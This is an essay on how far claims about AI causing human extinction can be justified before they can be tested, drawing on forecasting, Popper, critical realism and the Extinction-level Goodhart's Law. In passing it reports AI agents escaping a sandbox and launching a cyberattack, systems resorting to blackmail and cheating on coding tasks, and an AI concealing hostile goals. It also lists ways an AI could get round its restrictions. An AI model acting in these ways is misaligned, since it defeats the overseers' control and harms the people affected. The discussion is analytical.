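# What justifies belief in claims about AI futures that cannot yet be tested

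## Claims about the future of AI and why they cannot yet be tested

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where it will lead. Some expect systems far more capable than any human, and think these could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everyone. Others expect nothing of the kind. The predicted events are years or decades away, so neither side can point to an outcome. Whether either side has good grounds for its view is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. The central term here is justification, which is what makes a belief reasonable to hold on the available evidence, whether or not it proves true.

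The question is easiest to discuss with a definite example, such as the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (the "extinction claim"). Anyone who asserts that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100 is also making a claim about the rest of the century, and needs grounds for it too.

Both views reached a wide public in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within ten years. President Donald Trump called the fear a hoax and, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social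 posts* (2026), likened it to warnings about climate change. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also dismissed Coxon's warning (The Next Web, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

These people disagreed about how likely extinction is, more than about whether it will happen. Hubinger's figure is a probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at, say, 15% thinks humanity will probably survive. Two people can both expect survival and still disagree sharply about AI.

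### How ordinary predictions earn trust

Most predictions that people rely on have a track record. One day's weather cannot show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast, but many days can, because it should rain on about 30% of the days given that forecast. Forecasts are well calibrated if they pass this check at every probability. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, ran the check on almost 13 million rain forecasts that three providers issued for 734 American weather stations over two years. Most of the probabilities from the US National Weather Service failed a strict test of calibration, and they tended to be too low. In the warm half of the year, its three-day forecasts averaged about 16%, while rain fell about 22% of the time. The Service's forecasts still clearly beat a policy of quoting the average frequency of rain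 every day. The Weather Channel's eight- and nine-day forecasts did worse than that policy.

People can judge how much to trust a rain forecast because they can check how often past forecasts were right. *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a school reading from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, reports that five-day forecasts are right about 90% of the time, seven-day forecasts about 80%, and forecasts of ten days or more about half.

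An asteroid forecast is a harder case because it concerns a single event. Astronomers first observed 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and within weeks they calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate changed quickly as observations came in. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.004% before the end of the month.

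It is reasonable to believe before 2032 that this asteroid will miss, because the same physics has passed tests on other objects. In January 2024, a NASA system gave warning of a one-metre asteroid 95 minutes before it reached the atmosphere over Germany (NASA, 2024). The prediction was accurate to within one second and about 100 metres, according to *How NASA predicted the Jan. 21 asteroid crash over Germany* (2024). It can therefore be reasonable to trust a forecast before its date arrives if the method has a good record on similar cases, but no method for forecasting human extinction has such a record.

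Even the best of these forecasts goes beyond its evidence. The philosopher David Hume made this point in 1739, and Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma. Someone who concludes that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because bread always has is assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences from habit, not reasoning. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone has answered him, but the problem applies to bread, rain and asteroids as much as to AI, so it is no special objection to the extinction claim or to its denial. It also doesn't explain why these two claims are so much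 harder to justify than a forecast of rain.

### Four obstacles to a test

The most obvious obstacle to testing these claims is that their dates have not come. The year 2100 is more than seventy years off, and many of the people now arguing about it will not live to see who was right. Some claims have earlier dates, and by late 2036 it will be clear whether humanity survived the decade Hubinger had in mind. But survival would not show that his figure was wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a 30% chance of rain, and there will not be many similar decades to check it against. Some forecasts can be checked before their date. Astronomers could compare the position of the asteroid 2024 YR4 with its predicted orbit whenever they could see it. But with AI, people disagree about which observations before 2100 would count as signs that humanity was on course for extinction.

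Vague terms are another obstacle. Bickel and his co-authors counted rain when a station reported a measurable amount within a set window of hours, which left little room to dispute whether it had rained. Forecasts about AI are seldom so exact. Many people state their fears as a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will bring doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that doom may mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for arriving at the number. Someone who says 20% and someone who says 5% may be estimating the chances of different outcomes. Predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental work, have the same problem. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) carries a headline in which the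 chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia declares that AGI has arrived, but people who predicted AGI for 2040 need not accept that this proves them wrong.

"Extinction" is a clearer word than "doom", since either some humans are alive or none are, but the word "cause" in the extinction claim is ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, two people could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether the cause was AI or the group, and so about whether the claim would be true.

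Many warnings about AI are also conditional. The usual one is that AI will kill people if companies keep building it as they do now. Those who believe this have a strong reason to prevent the condition from being met. Unlike the weather, companies and governments may respond to forecasts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated digital space and launched a cyberattack on the platform Hugging Face. He thinks such incidents have made agreements between American labs on the pace of development more viable.

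If the labs do reach an agreement and people are alive in 2100, Coxon's critics could say that the danger was never real, and his defenders could say that the agreement removed it. Survival would be consistent with both claims. If governments regulate AI, an optimist's claim that nothing terrible would happen if they left it alone would be just as hard to test. If a space agency deflected an asteroid, astronomers could still calculate where it would have gone, but nobody can yet do that for a course of AI development that people avoided. The extinction claim as worded above is unconditional, so survival would refute it whatever the reason. But anyone who estimates its chances has to guess what people will do, which depends partly on estimates like that one.

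If the extinction claim is true, nobody will be around to record it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test the claim by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. They add that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one.

Kovarik and his co-authors ask whether a theoretical model could replace the experiment. They take one argument for the risk, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a powerful enough AI pursues it to the extreme, and work out what a model must contain to bear on that argument. The modelled world would need parts that the AI can dismantle for resources, outcomes that stand for human extinction, and ways round the restrictions that designers impose. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve. They take no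 position on whether the risk is real, but conclude that it might be invisible to existing scientific methods either way. They allow that researchers could perhaps split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model.

No human will ever be able to confirm the extinction claim, but people alive after 2100 could confirm that it was false. The claim is therefore falsifiable in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, although the investor Marc Andreessen, whose argument *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, treats arguments for extinction risk as unfalsifiable speculation. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has been wrong, but people would find the same record however great the risk had been, because only survivors can compile one. Critics who cite these failed predictions have to allow for that.

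### Truth, justification and reasonable action

When a claim cannot yet be tested, people easily confuse whether it is true, whether someone is justified in believing it, and whether it is reasonable to act on it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 helps to separate these questions. After astronomers had ruled out any serious danger to Earth, they still gave it a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 eliminated that chance. NASA (2026) explained that knowledge of the orbit had improved but the orbit had not shifted, so the asteroid had been on course to miss all along. Astronomers who took the 4.3% seriously were still justified, given what they had measured. Someone who had predicted a miss because of a dream would have been right but unjustified.

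Humanity may well survive to 2100, and people who now call the danger a hoax will then have been right that AI would not destroy the world by that date. Whether their belief is justified today depends on their reasons for it. Trump compares warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, but this comparison gives no information about AI. Coxon's reasons need the same scrutiny. According to Constantin, Coxon said he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. This is decent evidence that he is sincere, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do. His former colleagues' agreement may be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether people in their position can forecast what AI will do.

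A good case for precaution does not show that the extinction claim is true, because it can be reasonable to prepare for an unlikely disaster. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notification when an asteroid's chance of impact passes 1%, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* explains. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, when a miss was still about 99% likely. The warning was reasonable whether or not anyone at the network believed the asteroid would hit. Similarly, a government could reasonably prepare for an AI disaster that it thinks unlikely. A person who thinks disaster likely could also reasonably oppose a particular measure as useless.

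### Possible, plausible and probable

Arguments about AI often switch between "possible", "plausible" and "probable" as if they meant the same thing. An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a route to it from the present that fits what is known at each step. It is probable if it is more likely to happen than not. When Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, the phrase, taken literally, meant only that the event is possible. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a much stronger claim, but it does not by itself mean that extinction is probable.

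Showing that a possible future is also plausible requires working through the details. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND described how a team examined ways in which AI might kill everyone. The team judged that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but probably survivable, because even an AI that targeted the most fuel-dense places on the planet would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but the team also considered combinations of pathogens and judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

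None of this shows how probable a scenario is. A plausible scenario can still be very unlikely, since every step in it has to happen, and adding detail tends to make it more convincing while making it less probable. Sceptics can make an error too, when they conclude that something will not happen because nobody has shown that it is probable.

### Three accounts of justification

Philosophers have offered several accounts of what could justify a belief so long before it can be tested. Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of anyone's mind and that people can know it, though always fallibly. In the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar's version, scientists look for the mechanisms that produce events. A critical realist would base beliefs about AI in 2100 on what AI systems tend to do and why.

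Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. A person holds a credence, a probability between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly they believe a claim, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. On this view, everyone needs a credence in the extinction claim that fits the evidence, but they don't have to answer yes or no to it.

Pragmatists, in the tradition of the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey, start from inquiry, in which people investigate a real doubt until they reach a belief they can act on. On this view, a belief about the future of AI is justified if it comes from an inquiry that is working well and the people who hold it stay ready to correct it.

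## Whether an untestable claim can be justified at all

Critical realists, Bayesians and pragmatists all assume that a belief about AI can be reasonable before anyone can test it. Some critics reject that assumption. Their strongest argument is that people constantly come up with persuasive ideas about the world, most of which are wrong, and that we identify the good ones by testing them all and rejecting those that fail. Without a test, people cannot tell a true story from a merely vivid one, and they can go on believing either without consequence. If this argument is right, nobody has grounds to believe that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and governments should not act as though such grounds exist.

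### What Popper's criterion was for

Critics who argue this way usually appeal to Karl Popper. As a young man in Vienna, Popper compared Einstein's physics with the psychoanalysis of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he was struck that Einstein's theory could have failed a test, while psychoanalysts could explain any human behaviour. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed very unlikely on the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought Marxism had once met this standard, because Marx made real predictions, but stopped meeting it when Marxists added new assumptions whenever a prediction failed.

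Popper's falsifiability criterion separates science from non-science, not reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones. He counted logic as non-science and accepted that unscientific theories could be enlightening. He also thought scientists should prefer bold theories to probable ones, since the more content a theory has, the easier it is to refute and the less likely it is to be true. The claim that an asteroid will destroy Paris next Tuesday is falsifiable, but nobody should believe it.

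A critic who argues that a claim is unjustified because it is unfalsifiable needs a further premise that Popper's criterion doesn't supply. But Popper also complained that psychoanalysis could fit any evidence. If a theory would have fitted the evidence however it turned out, the fit is no reason to believe the theory.

### Predicting history

Popper had another argument, which threatens forecasts about AI more directly. He set it out in five steps in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what scientists will find out tomorrow would already know it. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. So no theory of history can support predictions in the way theoretical physics does. "Historicists", Popper's word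 for people who hoped to find such a theory, were therefore attempting the impossible.

Popper held that history is unpredictable only to the extent that new knowledge shapes it, and that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. This limit on his argument does not exempt the extinction claim, because whether AI kills everyone depends heavily on what researchers discover about building and controlling it.

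The weak point is the step about knowledge, which is convincing about the content of a discovery but less convincing about whether someone will make it or what people will be able to do with it. Long before anyone could design an aeroplane, people guessed that humans would fly one day, because birds already did. Guesses like this can also be badly wrong. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought it very unlikely that people would ever get useful amounts of energy out of the atom.

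Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses Popper's argument to criticise longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. It also summarises the replies of Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel allowed that Popper might be right about some technical sense of "predict". But he argued that economic and technological development are unpredictable in that sense too, and people still have to plan for them, which requires quantifying their uncertainty. He thought AI was harder to forecast than the climate, but not a different kind of problem.

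Masrani thinks forecasting AI is a different kind of problem from forecasting the climate. Climate scientists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters rely on trends, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. *The Population Bomb*, which forecast mass famines in the 1970s, made this mistake by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and that technology would not improve.

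Masrani is right about trends, but climate forecasts and AI forecasts differ less than they seem to. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon people emit, which depends partly on what they invent. Climate scientists therefore project the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed. AI researchers can also make conditional forecasts, about what will happen if companies keep building more capable systems with present methods. They have no basis as solid as the physics of greenhouse gases, so their forecasts deserve less trust, probably much less. But weaker evidence doesn't make every opinion about AI unreasonable.

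Popper's argument also counts against confident denials, because if nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, nobody can predict that researchers will fail to build AGI. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. Nvidia's chief executive has since declared that AGI has arrived, and although that depends heavily on what the term means, a prediction of AGI within fifty years no longer seems absurd.

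So people can still forecast in probabilities if they accept Popper's argument. The argument is a reason to spread belief over many outcomes, and it is hard to reconcile with a credence very close to 0 or 1 in the extinction claim unless someone has strong evidence of another kind. But it doesn't determine what the credence should be, so a person who says 10% still has to explain where that number comes from.

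Claims about the future are also harder to justify the more specific they are. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described a trade-off between the detail of an estimate and its security. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall can be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards, but the last estimate is useless. The same trade-off applies to forecasts. It is nearly certain that AI will have changed how people work by 2100. The extinction claim is much more specific, and "an AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus in the 2050s" is even more so. Each claim is easier to refute than the one before it and less likely to be true.

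The trade-off gives an initial advantage to the claim that "AI will not cause human extinction by 2100", because that claim is compatible with many outcomes, including a golden age, a century of dictatorship and the bankruptcy of every AI company. The extinction claim requires one outcome, though it could come about in many ways. Rescher's point doesn't determine how large the advantage is. The advantage also applies only to the bare denial, so an optimist who adds that AI will make nearly everyone rich loses some of it.

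### Andreessen's charge and the same charge in reverse

Marc Andreessen brought the complaint about falsifiability to a wide audience in June 2023 with an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen calls the position of people who fear extinction non-scientific. He asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He complains that the main answer he hears is that he can't prove it won't happen.

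If that is the answer, Andreessen is right to reject it. It shows only that extinction is possible, and there are many unlikely disasters that nobody can rule out. But he begins his own essay by claiming that AI will not destroy the world, and his questions apply to that claim too. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. This is a claim about every AI system anyone will ever build, and he doesn't say what would falsify it.

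No amount of survival could refute the claim that AI will kill everyone some day, since the day might still be coming. The claim that AI will never kill everyone is falsifiable in logic, but only the catastrophe itself would contradict it. If both claims are about what happens by 2100, both are falsifiable, but only the extinction claim could ever be known to have failed, because nobody would survive to learn that the denial was wrong. An optimist who values exposure to refutation therefore runs less risk of being shown wrong than the pessimist does.

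Andreessen also argues from history. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that a panic doesn't show there is nothing to worry about, which matters because a run of false alarms is a trend in Masrani's sense. Other optimists also rely on forecasts. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That may well happen, but it is no easier to test today than a forecast of disaster. The same study found that, after adjusting for topic, optimists and pessimists drew on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) likewise blames vague concepts for unfounded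 claims, both apocalyptic and utopian.

A critic could accept all this and consistently conclude that nobody should believe either side, but that conclusion gives no reason to expect that AI will be safe. The blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, calls it a fallacy to move from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine". Someone who has no idea what AI will do has no grounds for calling the danger a hoax.

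A better defence of the optimists is that disbelief is the sensible starting point for any claim as extreme as human extinction. That may be right, but this defence relies on a reason for thinking extinction unlikely, such as the fact that no earlier technology has killed everyone, and not on whether the claim can be falsified. People can weigh that reason against others.

### When missing early predictions count against a theory

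Some claims are unfalsifiable in principle, because no possible observation would contradict them. One example is "AI systems have hostile intentions that will never affect anything they do", and it is unclear what believing this would mean. Other claims are uncheckable only in practice, because the observation that would settle them is out of reach, too expensive or too dangerous to make. The extinction claim is uncheckable in this second sense. So was the claim that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, until astronomers had a telescope that could follow it far enough.

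A claim's being uncheckable in practice cannot be evidence that it is false. Its denial can't be checked either, and one of the two must be true, so a rule that counted against both would be useless. But uncheckability can be a reason to distrust someone who is very sure. The strength of that reason depends on whether their theory should have produced something checkable by now.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this more careful version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien goals and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors want evidence for the underlying theory of how training shapes an AI, though they agree it would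 be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligent systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite present systems, including one that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the fact that most AI systems seem friendly, because companies train them to seem so. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning is too broad, because it would also suggest that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be a poisoner.

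Two of their complaints conflict, however. They say that the theory makes no clear predictions, but also that it would most naturally lead people to expect AIs to plot against humanity now, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the theory does imply that, it is testable and has done badly on a test. The complaints fit together best as a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, who in the critics' view reinterpret the theory after every surprise, as Popper thought the Marxists had done. Popper's remedy, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", would help here whichever side is right.

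Whether a theory should yield early predictions depends on the reasoning behind its conclusion. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth has calculated its orbit, which also gives its position next week. If the astronomer couldn't say where to point a telescope, there would be no reason to believe in the collision. An epidemiologist who forecasts millions of infections by the fifth month must also have an estimate for the second. Both forecasts depend on what happens at earlier stages, so if the forecaster can't describe those stages, we have strong reason to doubt the forecast.

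In other cases the end is easier to predict than the path. A beginner who plays a top chess program will lose, though nobody can say by which moves. A chemist may know how a reaction will settle without being able to describe the unstable compounds that form along the way. Some people who expect catastrophe say the same of AI. They can't predict the steps, but they say they know who wins when one side is far more capable. But confidence in the chess case comes from a huge number of finished games, and in the chemical case from measurements of similar reactions. There is no such record for humanity and a superintelligence, and it is not obvious that the two would be opponents at all.

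A theory can also imply that there will be no warning. If a capable AI with hostile goals would hide them until it was sure of winning, people should expect it to behave well until then. People who think AI is safe also expect good behaviour. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory, so good behaviour doesn't favour either view. Bad behaviour may not help much either. When OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated digital space in July 2026, pessimists could take it as the start of what they feared. An optimist who expects engineers to find and fix such problems one by one, as Barnett and his co-authors do, could count it as one of those problems.

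The no-warning theory could still be true, but events so far don't support it, so any confidence in it has to come from somewhere else. How much a person should be able to predict depends on how strong their claim is. A person who puts extinction at 99% is claiming to understand AI well enough to exclude nearly every other outcome, and should therefore be able to predict something unusual about the next few years. The same is true of someone who is 99% sure that all will be well. A person who puts extinction at 10%, roughly where Hubinger's estimate begins, is claiming to understand much less and can be expected to make fewer predictions.

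### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

If neither experience nor early predictions can settle the matter, perhaps a mathematical model could. Kovarik and colleagues worked out what such a model would need, starting from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one of their examples, an AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the idea that almost every goal would be fatal to humanity if an AI pursued it far enough. The weak version does not specify how far that is.

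They explain their method with an example in which Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Assessing Bob's argument doesn't require a model accurate enough to predict the real flight, but it does require one in which the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose, however good it is in other ways.

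Kovarik and his co-authors treat the argument for extinction the same way. Each step relies on some feature of the world, and nobody can judge that step using a model that lacks the feature.

| Step in the argument | What a model must have | A world that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers cannot specify human values perfectly | Things like "human" and "harm" that consist of simpler parts | A game with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
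| Almost any imperfect goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can modify or dismantle almost completely | An online conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
| A powerful AI gets round any restrictions | At least one way round them | A model of Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

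For the last step, they list four ways to get round a constraint, using the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that had no orders, rub out the chalk, or find a trick its designers never imagined.

Kovarik and colleagues add two requirements that are not specific to this argument. First, the people who build the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a medieval war. Second, for a rigorous result, a team of outstanding experts should be able to work out the best strategy for each goal the AI might have and prove that it is at least close to optimal. Experts can do this for simple toy problems and some versions of poker, but not for the real world or for any of the worlds that Kovarik and colleagues devised to illustrate their conditions. This difficulty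 is why they suggest that the risk might be invisible to science.

This is a weaker result than the phrase "invisible to science" suggests. These are necessary conditions, and it is plausible but unproven that no solvable model could meet them all. The analysis covers one route to extinction, in which developers unintentionally build an AI with the wrong goals, and leaves out deliberate misuse. It also assumes an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, so even if the weak law were proved, establishing the extinction claim would still require showing that someone will build a powerful enough AI by 2100.

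So the paper identifies a limit on rigorous modelling of the whole problem and a reason to avoid full-scale experiments. That doesn't rule out other evidence about the risk. Researchers can experiment on a simulated world that is too complicated to solve, as the authors note, and they also run experiments on present AI systems. People have learned about other untried catastrophes piece by piece. Nobody has fought a global nuclear war, but the team at RAND could still assess its main effects one at a time.

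Kovarik and his co-authors hope for something similar with AI, provided that the question splits into independent parts, which it may not. Whether an AI's goals matter depends on whether restrictions on it hold, which depends on how capable it is. Without a model of how the parts interact, people have to rely on long verbal arguments, in which mistakes are easy to miss. That is a good reason to be less confident in any conclusion, including that AI is safe, since no one has a rigorous model for that either.

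### Support without a test

Physicists have faced a similar problem with string theory. Many have trusted it for decades, although experiments cannot reach the energies at which its distinctive effects would appear. The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that their trust can be reasonable, because a theory can gain support from facts about the research around it as well as from tests of its predictions. He calls this non-empirical confirmation. The name is a little misleading, since people also learn those facts by observation.

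Its best-known form is the no-alternatives argument. Suppose scientists have looked hard for another theory that explains the same facts and have not found one. They would expect this if few or no alternatives existed, and a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be right. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out conditions under which the failed search must raise a theory's probability.

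Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a theory has no rivals and a 50% chance that it has several. If it has none, it is true, and if it has several, it has a one-in-four chance of being true, so its overall probability is 62.5%. If scientists would find an existing rival 60% of the time, a failed search raises the probability that there are no rivals to about 71%, and the probability of the theory to about 79%. But if the problem is so hard that they would find an existing rival only 10% of the time, a failed search is very weak evidence and raises the theory's probability to only about 64%.

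Dawid therefore also relies on the field's track record. If earlier theories without known rivals later passed their tests, that suggests scientists in the field are good at finding rivals where they exist. Particle physicists can point to the Higgs particle, which theorists proposed in 1964 and experimenters detected in 2012. Some physicists, including George Ellis and Joe Silk, object that even a good track record is no substitute for testing the theory itself.

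The extinction claim is a poor candidate for this kind of support. LeCun, Barnett and many others have described futures in which people keep AI under control, so extinction isn't the only account. The claim also forecasts a single event that depends on human choices, which even a theory that explained every known fact about AI would leave open. No earlier extinction forecasts have come true, and if one had, nobody would be left to record it. The denial of the claim is no better a candidate, because its defenders can't say that people have looked for other outcomes and found none.

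Some pessimists argue that researchers have looked for a reliable way to control an AI far more capable than people and have not found one, so there may be none to find. This has the form of a no-alternatives argument, and it deserves some weight. It deserves much weight only if researchers would probably have found a method had one existed. That is hard to claim when they began looking so recently and nobody has yet been able to examine the systems they hope to control.

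## Critical realism: reasoning from mechanisms and tendencies

People can study what might cause human extinction without waiting to see whether it happens. For example, they can ask how AI systems acquire their goals, or what stops a dangerous system from doing harm. Critical realists think that knowledge of such causes can justify beliefs about the future. But the name "critical realism" covers both Wendell Bell's theory of when a belief is reasonable and Roy Bhaskar's theory of what scientists discover about the world. Bell, an American sociologist who helped to build the academic study of the future, made his version the framework of a two-volume textbook. *Approaching Foresight through Critical Realism*, an article about foresight work in Thailand, remarks that the field seems to have ignored critical realism, which may be true of Bhaskar's version but not of Bell's.

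### Bell's rule for provisional belief

Bell took his theory from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Peter Bishop, who reviewed the textbook for Actuarial Futures (1998), placed the theory midway between positivism and the postmodern reaction against it. Bell agreed with the positivists that people can have true beliefs about an objective world, and with the postmodernists that nobody can be certain which of their beliefs are true. He therefore asked whether a person has good reason to believe a proposition, rather than asking for proof of it. Bishop explains that if such a belief later proves false, Bell would say the person was mistaken but had been reasonable to believe it.

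Bell saw little philosophical difference between justifying beliefs about the past and justifying beliefs about the future, because claims about the past, such as those about the Roman economy, can't be proved beyond all doubt either. The practical difference is large, since historians can look for more physical evidence, such as Roman coins, and the future has not yet left any.

Bell also had a rule for deciding which beliefs are reasonable. In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, he wrote that people may provisionally accept a falsifiable assertion as true if it survives serious efforts to refute it by logic and evidence. He liked Richard Henshel's remark that conferences about the future attract more frauds than any others, but also produce more important ideas. Bell hoped the rule would separate the ideas from the frauds. He thought this was especially important in a field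 whose members want others to act on what they say, because they have a duty not to mislead people.

This rule is hard to apply to the extinction claim. The claim is falsifiable and nobody has refuted it, but the same is true of its denial, and Bell can't have meant that people may accept both. An assertion survives an attempt to refute it only if the attempt could have succeeded. Neither claim has survived such an attempt, because the decisive test of both comes at the end of the century.

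Critics can already examine the reasoning behind each claim. They can look for contradictions, check its assumptions about present AI systems, and ask whether similar reasoning has failed elsewhere. Barnett and his co-authors did this when they argued that current systems misbehave in human rather than alien ways. An argument that survives a lot of this criticism deserves more trust than one that nobody has examined. But most of the criticism tests the argument's premises about the present, and the inference from present systems to much more capable ones could still be wrong.

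If people apply Bell's rule strictly, they can provisionally accept some premises on each side, but not yet the extinction claim or its denial. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide how seriously to take the danger in the meantime. The rule also doesn't account for someone like Hubinger, who neither accepts the extinction claim nor dismisses it. Bell's theory doesn't explain how knowledge of the present could support a conclusion about the future, but Bhaskar's theory offers an explanation.

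### Bhaskar on experiments and open systems

Bhaskar started from a puzzle about laboratory experiments, which he explained in an interview with Buch Hansen (2005). An experimenter shuts out every mechanism except the one under study, which creates an artificially closed system where a causal law becomes apparent. The experimenter assumes that the law also operates outside the laboratory, because otherwise nobody could learn anything about the rest of the world from the experiment. But outside the laboratory many mechanisms act at once, and the regular sequence of cause and effect usually disappears. Bhaskar concluded that followers of Hume were wrong to think that a causal law is a regular sequence of events.

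Bhaskar held that a law describes what a thing tends to do because of how it is made. A book on a shelf has a tendency to fall, which the shelf counteracts. Gravity acts on the book the whole time, even though nothing observable happens. Bhaskar therefore distinguished between what people experience, what happens, and the structures and powers that make things happen. A power may go unused, and a tendency may be at work without producing its usual effect.

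A system is closed, in Bhaskar's sense, only if nothing variable disturbs it from outside and nothing inside it changes in kind. AI development meets neither condition. Wars, elections and chip shortages disturb it from outside, and AI systems change with each generation.

The distinction between tendencies and events is useful when events seem to contradict a theory. In *Roundtable* (Isaksen, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2024), a discussion among critical realists, Leigh Price gave the example of a pause in global warming. Such a pause would not show that greenhouse gases have stopped warming the planet, because volcanic dust might be reflecting more sunlight. Similarly, a long period without serious harm from AI systems would not show that AI has no dangerous tendencies.

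This reasoning could also protect any theory from any evidence, which was Popper's complaint about the Marxists. The climate example avoids this danger because scientists can measure volcanic dust without assuming anything about global warming. So anyone who claims that a counteracting force prevented a predicted event should have evidence of that force besides the event's absence.

### From observation to mechanism

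Scientists often cannot observe a mechanism, so they infer it from its effects. Critical realists call this inference retroduction. Price illustrated it with swans. Someone who has only seen white swans might expect the next one to be white, relying on the assumption that Hume questioned. A biologist asks what makes swans white and finds the answer in their genes. The biologist then has a reason to expect white swans and can also say what sort of bird would be an exception.

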